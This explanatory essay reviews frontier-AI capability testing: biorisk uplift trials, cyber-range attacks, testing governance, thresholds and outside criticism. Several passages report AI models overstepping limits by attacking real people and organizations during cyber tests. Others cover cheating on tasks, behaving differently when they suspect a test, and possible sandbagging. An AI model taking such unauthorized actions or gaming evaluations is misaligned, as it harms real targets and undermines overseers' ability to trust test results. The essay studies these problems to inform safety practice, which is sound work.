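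The survey also illustrates the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion to ask forecasters about risk. Parry and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would therefore roughly double the initial estimate. It makes sense that risk would rise more slowly than uplift, since the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices.

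These numbers are uncertain. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the result and one another's answers, but their agreement does not make the estimate accurate.

### Skilled attackers and the case for regular trials

Novices may be the wrong people to test, because skilled users are likely to benefit from a new model first. Someone with training asks better questions and notices wrong answers. Past attackers often had expertise, too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. A company that waits until novices succeed in a trial may therefore act too late.

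The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with PhDs would include an average of 0.2. For the two groups to pose the same risk, a malicious biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a malicious novice. A gap that large is possible if novices almost never succeed, but it becomes less plausible as models improve novices' chances.

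METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the Active Site trial, wants studies of experts to begin now. These studies will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, novel research has no established procedure to measure success against, and the work could produce dangerous knowledge.

Such trials are also slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about every six months instead of trying to fit them around each release, and using benchmarks for the models that appear in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate for LAB-Bench, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money.

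The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report similarly suggests using simulations from time to time to measure the risk from available models in general, then applying the result to individual models. This requires comparing models, so it is least reliable for a model much stronger than those in the trial. METR adds that its schedule only suits releases that a company can reverse. If a trial reveals a danger six months later, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

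### Attacks on simulated computer networks

Cyberattack simulations avoid much of this expense because the model can attempt the whole attack without human volunteers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

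By December, two OpenAI models had successfully attacked a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had modelled likely threats and had the security design reviewed.

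Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the runs were independent, a model with a success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 less than one time in twenty. This evidence is therefore much stronger than the laboratory trial's, though all 12 runs were against the same network.

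AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result concerns pre-mitigation risk and does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. There was also no security team to notice the attack and respond, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result comes close to Meta's threshold of a model that can automatically break into a well-protected corporate network. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra would meet it depends on whether a network without active defenders counts as well protected. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

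The Frontier Model Forum's call for containment has also become more urgent, because a model that can break into a simulated network may be able to cause harm outside it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

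## Timing, responsibility and outside criticism

An AI agent can attack real people during a test, long before anyone releases its model. A company that waits until launch to test for this ability may be too late, so the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report also covers when to test, who should run the tests and who should act on the results.

### When to test

The Frontier Model Forum bases the timing of a test on how the harm would come about. Amateurs who want help with a weapon generally need a widely available model, so a company can test for that risk shortly before release. Other abilities may need attention during development, because a model that can act by itself might do something unexpected inside the company, and a deceptive one could undermine the tests. Sophisticated attackers might also steal a model before the company releases it.

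A large company cannot assess every model that its research groups train, so some developers may set a cut-off for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or arithmetic steps. They would then assess a model below the cut-off only if it has specialised abilities, for example because it learned mainly from biological sequences. A cut-off is easy to apply because planners know roughly how much compute a model will need, but compute is only a rough guide to ability. Suppose, for example, that the cut-off is 10²⁶ operations and a new training method achieves the same results with a third of the compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then match an older design trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, but the developer would not assess it. Research and testing teams therefore often also consider improvements in method and whether the company plans the model as a major launch.

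Once training begins, cheap automated tests can act as early indicators. One of them is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ],

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. An unusually steep fall on virology papers would suggest that the model is learning the subject quickly, though it would not show whether the model could help anyone in a laboratory.

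The Forum accepts that nobody can reliably translate such measures into real-world abilities. The measures are most useful for spotting when a model departs from the pattern of earlier ones. The company can then test it more thoroughly, tighten security for the rest of training or limit internal use. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

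The Forum estimates that a relative capability assessment takes days. It estimates that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if early results raise concerns. The Forum gives no figure for threat simulations, but a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes far too long to fit between training and launch. A company can instead add safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and finish testing during a limited release. This works best if the company can quickly change or withdraw the model and any harm would build up gradually.

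Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving outside testers only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into that model-sharing platform during a cyber evaluation. The problem had arisen much earlier in development. The Forum had recognised this kind of danger in 2025 but offered little help in dealing with it, noting that assessing models during training still posed technical problems that needed more research.

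### Who tests and who decides

A company that wants to launch a model has a reason to interpret ambiguous results generously. The Forum describes several ways to limit this conflict of interest, some common and others optional.

| Measure | How the Forum describes its use |
|---|---|
| A testing team separate from the team building the model | "Most" developers have one |
| Enough computing power and model access for testers | Developers "typically" take steps to provide it |
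| Decision-makers with the authority to stop a release or further training | "Typically" true of the people a company designates |
| Separation between those who test and those who decide | Developers "may choose" it |
| Internal reviewers who challenge the testers' methods | "Some" developers "may" use them for certain releases |
| A written test plan before testing starts | "Some" developers "may" write one "at times" |

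Separating testers from decision-makers lets the testers report bad news without being responsible for the launch date. Naming the decision-makers, who formally accept any remaining risk, prevents responsibility from spreading so widely that nobody is accountable.

The last measure is preregistration, in which the team records its questions, methods, scoring rules and planned analysis before testing so that nobody can quietly change them to get a more convenient answer. The Forum considers this undesirable in some cases because the field is young and testers often discover flaws in their design only after they start.

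James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that the plan should specify in advance at least the attacker's skills, money and time. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial, and notes that medicine and economics have suffered from biased reporting where researchers made no such commitments. Company policies often describe attackers as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining these terms, so testers have little guidance on, for example, whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred.

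The number of attempts can decide the result. If a model succeeds on 3% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, in five attempts and 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, in a hundred. A company that picks the number of attempts after seeing the results could make the same model look safe or dangerous.

A team can preregister a plan and still change it, as long as it discloses the change, so the Forum's objection is weaker than it appears. The Active Site researchers disclosed which analysis they had added after seeing their results, so readers could give it less weight.

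Public reports rarely give outsiders enough detail to check a company's conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the published chemical and biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. None of the three reports fully described how testers had elicited the model's abilities or specified what result would have disproved the company's conclusion.

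### Suspecting a test and underperforming on it

All these procedures depend on a model's score reflecting its ability. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that sandbagging by a model acting on its own "does not yet appear to be a significant risk". Some models could manipulate test results when told to, but only in basic ways. A few developers had begun taking precautions, such as cross-checking a model's answers and looking for suspicious patterns in its written reasoning.

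Evidence from the end of that year was consistent with this. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

Models have since become much more likely to suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, examines this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

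This figure measures suspicion of being tested, which need not affect a model's performance. For sandbagging to make a dangerous model look safe, the model would also have to hold back an ability without testers noticing.

Anthropic has published a measure more closely tied to behaviour. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2's conduct, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the model behaved better, worked less hard or did something else.

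*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 behaved more honestly when told of a test, which is different from hiding a skill, but a model that adjusts its honesty to a test might also be able to adjust its effort.

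In another case, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI cyber test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them anyway. A model trying to conceal its hacking skills would have held back. AISI has also caught models cheating on capability tests, which can make the models look more capable than they are.

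None of these findings involves a model hiding a dangerous ability on its own initiative. But they make the Forum's 2025 reassurance less useful, because it came from a time when models recognised tests less often. AISI also found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, which makes one of the precautions the Forum described less effective. Testers therefore have more reason to compare a model's final scores with its early indicators and investigate any surprising drop.

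### Criticism of the underlying practices

The report seems to have attracted no published review, but outside critics have addressed the practices it describes. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This objection applies to the logic of the Forum's whole sequence, because a reassuring result can end the inquiry.

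Krueger is right that success and failure are different kinds of evidence. If a model completes a dangerous task once, it has the ability. If it fails, testers can conclude that it lacks the ability only if they chose the right task and brought out the model's full performance. The Forum acknowledges both conditions, so the disagreement is over how often companies can meet them. The conclusion seems safe for a small model that fails far easier tasks, but it is much harder to defend for the strongest models. In the same month as Krueger's testimony, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

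Zhang writes that the real-world effectiveness of safety frameworks remains largely untested and that companies might not keep their commitments under pressure. Zhang draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI examined what the frameworks actually promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Forum's members received these scores:

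| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |

These numbers look worse than they are. SaferAI chose an "aspirational" standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It also read only the frameworks, so a company with good but unpublished procedures would score poorly. The rankings also depend on the criteria. Another project, AI Lab Watch, considered more than the frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

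Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. It was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. The Forum describes decision-makers with clear authority as typical. Its members may well have them, but outsiders can seldom confirm this from the published policies. SaferAI also gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider", which appear throughout the Forum's own report. Such wording may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but it makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise.

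Companies can also change a commitment before it constrains them. xAI, which is not a Forum member, included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### How much capability is too much?

The 2025 report left open when an ability calls for more safeguards. Three weeks later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) returned to the question. The six members' biological thresholds differed in detail but all depended on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

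This agreement left two important terms open. The Forum acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant", so each company still had to use its own judgement. Companies also compared their models against different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used other publicly available research and tools.

Companies that run the same trial but use different baselines can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 2% with those of 2023 and 4% with the best public tools today. If a new model raises the chance to 5%, its uplift is 5 times against the 2021 baseline, 2.5 times against the 2023 baseline and 1.25 times against today's.

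The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the trade-offs between a fixed and a moving baseline. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from slipping, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline takes account of what attackers can already do, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though no single release looks alarming.

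Several members combine the two approaches. Anthropic used its 2023 baseline to judge a model without safeguards, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax requirements in response to a competitor's release if it announced the change, kept stronger protections than the competitor and confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. SaferAI warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the industry. OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

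The Forum leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to public debate. That is reasonable, since companies have no mandate to decide how much danger everyone else should bear. But they keep releasing models while the debate goes on, and each release implies a decision about how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI argues that companies should state the probability and severity of harm they would accept, so that others can examine it. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate.

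### Outside testers and their access

Outside assessors could check some of these judgements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for them: confirming a company's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, probing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. The outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological judgement on Mythos 5.1, for example, examined the company's reasoning.

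The Forum holds that external assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work. It says that few organisations are qualified to do them and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. It also recommends giving assessors only the information they need, to protect trade secrets and the model.

Apollo Research goes much further and wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An assessor who receives only the finished model and a few documents would learn little about internal use or those procedures. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is strong for risks that arise before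 release. Minimal access makes more sense for a narrow job such as repeating a biology benchmark. Embedded evaluators may also find it harder to stay independent, so the company should not have sole control over what they publish.

### Legal weight

California and the European Union now give legal weight to the kind of framework the Forum's report supports, though neither has made the report itself binding. As SaferAI explains, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

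The California rule gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. A company that says it "may" preregister some tests can hardly break that commitment, whereas one that commits to preregistering every test can. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The European criteria should limit this problem somewhat, because they do not leave the content of a framework entirely to the company.

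In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum also asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI to a planned standard for testing and evaluation. It offered its technical report series, including *Frontier Capability Assessments*, as a record of the practices that the guidance should cover.
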